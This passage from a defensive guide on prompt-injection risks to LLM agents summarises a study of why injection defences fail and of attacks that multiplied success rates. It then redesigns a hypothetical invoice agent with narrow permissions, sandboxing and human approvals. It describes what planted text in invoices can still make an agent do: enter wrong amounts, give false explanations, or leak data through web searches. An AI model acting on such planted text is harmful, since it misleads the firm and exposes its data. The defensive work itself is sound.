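These systems can also fail. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of defences and traced their failures to six causes. Some defences gave the agent too much freedom in which tools it used or what values it passed to them. Others let hostile text leak out of the part of the system meant to contain it, relied on a model that misjudged the danger, or had rules that did not cover the attack. Models trained to resist injections often failed on unfamiliar ones.

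The researchers then designed three attacks around these weaknesses. Against particular defences, one multiplied the success rate by up to four and another by up to nearly five, while the third exposed a previously unknown vulnerability. Even a fivefold increase can leave the rate low if it started low. But the review assumed that the agent's memory and tool descriptions were trustworthy, so real agents can face attacks it did not consider.

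A second defence may add little if it has the same weakness as the first. If one injection scanner misses a reworded instruction, another may well miss it too. A fixed list of recipients and a container without network access make a better pair, because they would have to fail for different reasons.

### An invoice agent before and after

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm built its invoice agent on LangChain without an approval step. The agent reads incoming invoices, enters them in the accounts, answers suppliers and prepares payments. The developer gave it broad access so that permissions would never block its work, and the agent has all three properties.

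The table shows one way to reduce its permissions.

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming material | The whole mailbox | PDFs that ordinary software copies into an invoice folder |
| Firm's files | The whole shared drive, including the customer list | None |
| Commands | Any command, with internet access | No command tool; the PDF reader runs in a container without a network |
| Accounts | Create or change any record | Look up suppliers and create draft entries for existing ones |
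| Email | Any recipient | The bookkeeper and the accountant, at addresses stored in the program; others need approval |
| Payments | Prepare and submit | Prepare, using only the bank details on file; a person submits |
| Its own tools and instructions | Can change them | Cannot change them |

Most of the improvement comes from removing access to the customer list and the command line, which the agent never needed to process an invoice. Each remaining tool does one fixed thing, and a separate process holds the passwords for the mailbox and the accounts. Every call goes through one check that blocks any tool or value that isn't explicitly allowed. If the check crashes, the call has to fail. The agent also starts a fresh session for each invoice, so that text from one supplier can't affect another supplier's entry.

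McKerchar suggests that the developer first run the new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. This shows which legitimate work the rules would interrupt, but it provides no protection, so the developer should keep this period short and remove the unneeded tools before it starts.

If the software enforces these limits correctly, planted text can no longer make the agent send out the customer list, because the agent can't read the list and can't write to a stranger without approval. It also can't run an attacker's command, change a supplier's bank details or submit a payment. These actions remain blocked even if the model does everything the attacker asks. A flaw in the PDF reader could still let an attacker run code, but that code would run in a container without network access.

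Planted text can still put a wrong amount or due date in a draft entry. It can also lead the agent to match an invoice to the wrong supplier, or to send the accountant a false explanation for an unusual charge. A dishonest supplier can also invoice for work it never did, without any prompt injection. The firm has to compare invoices with its orders and delivery records to guard against these problems. Ordinary software can do part of this, for example by holding any invoice that differs from the order by more than a set amount.

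Four kinds of ordinary work now need a person's approval: adding a supplier, changing bank details, emailing a supplier and submitting payments. Suppose the firm receives 200 invoices a month and has 8 new suppliers, 2 changes of bank details, 15 questions to suppliers and 4 payment runs. The bookkeeper would get 29 approval requests that month. If every tool call needed approval and the agent made four calls per invoice, the bookkeeper would get 800.

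With 29 requests, the bookkeeper has time to check each one, provided the screen shows the full text and recipient of each email, and the old and new account numbers side by side for each change of bank details. Checking a change of bank details also means calling the supplier at the number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

The firm could go further, because most of this job doesn't need an agent. An ordinary program could open each PDF, use a model without tools to extract the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date, and create the draft. The order of steps would be fixed, as in CaMeL, and planted text could affect only those four values. The firm would lose some flexibility with unusual invoices, which the program could pass to the bookkeeper.

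### Keeping the protection in place

All of this describes one version of the agent on one day. The firm should pin the versions of the framework, the model and each connector, so that none changes without someone deciding to update it. Old versions keep their known flaws, so the firm should apply security fixes quickly, after a short run of its own tests. Pinning also doesn't freeze what the vendor controls remotely, such as Claude Code's feature flags, so someone still has to check the starting mode now and then.

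After each update, the default needs to be recorded again on a fresh profile and compared with the last record. Then the settings on the computers people actually use need to be checked. Allow rules need regular review, starting with any that cover all shell commands or an interpreter such as Python. Rules that nobody can explain should be deleted. If deleting one interrupts real work, the user can replace it with a narrower rule.

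McKerchar advises companies to stop agents from installing MCP servers or plugins by themselves. An agent can propose a new tool as a change to a shared file, with automatic checks on its format, but a person has to approve the change before it takes effect. McKerchar also recommends logging what agents write to memory.

A change of model or tools calls for a new test, even if every permission stays the same. A cheaper model may follow planted text far more often, as Mellafe Zuvic's comparison showed. A new tool can change one of the three facts. If the firm gives its invoice agent a web search to look up unfamiliar suppliers, the agent can send information out through its searches despite the limits on email.
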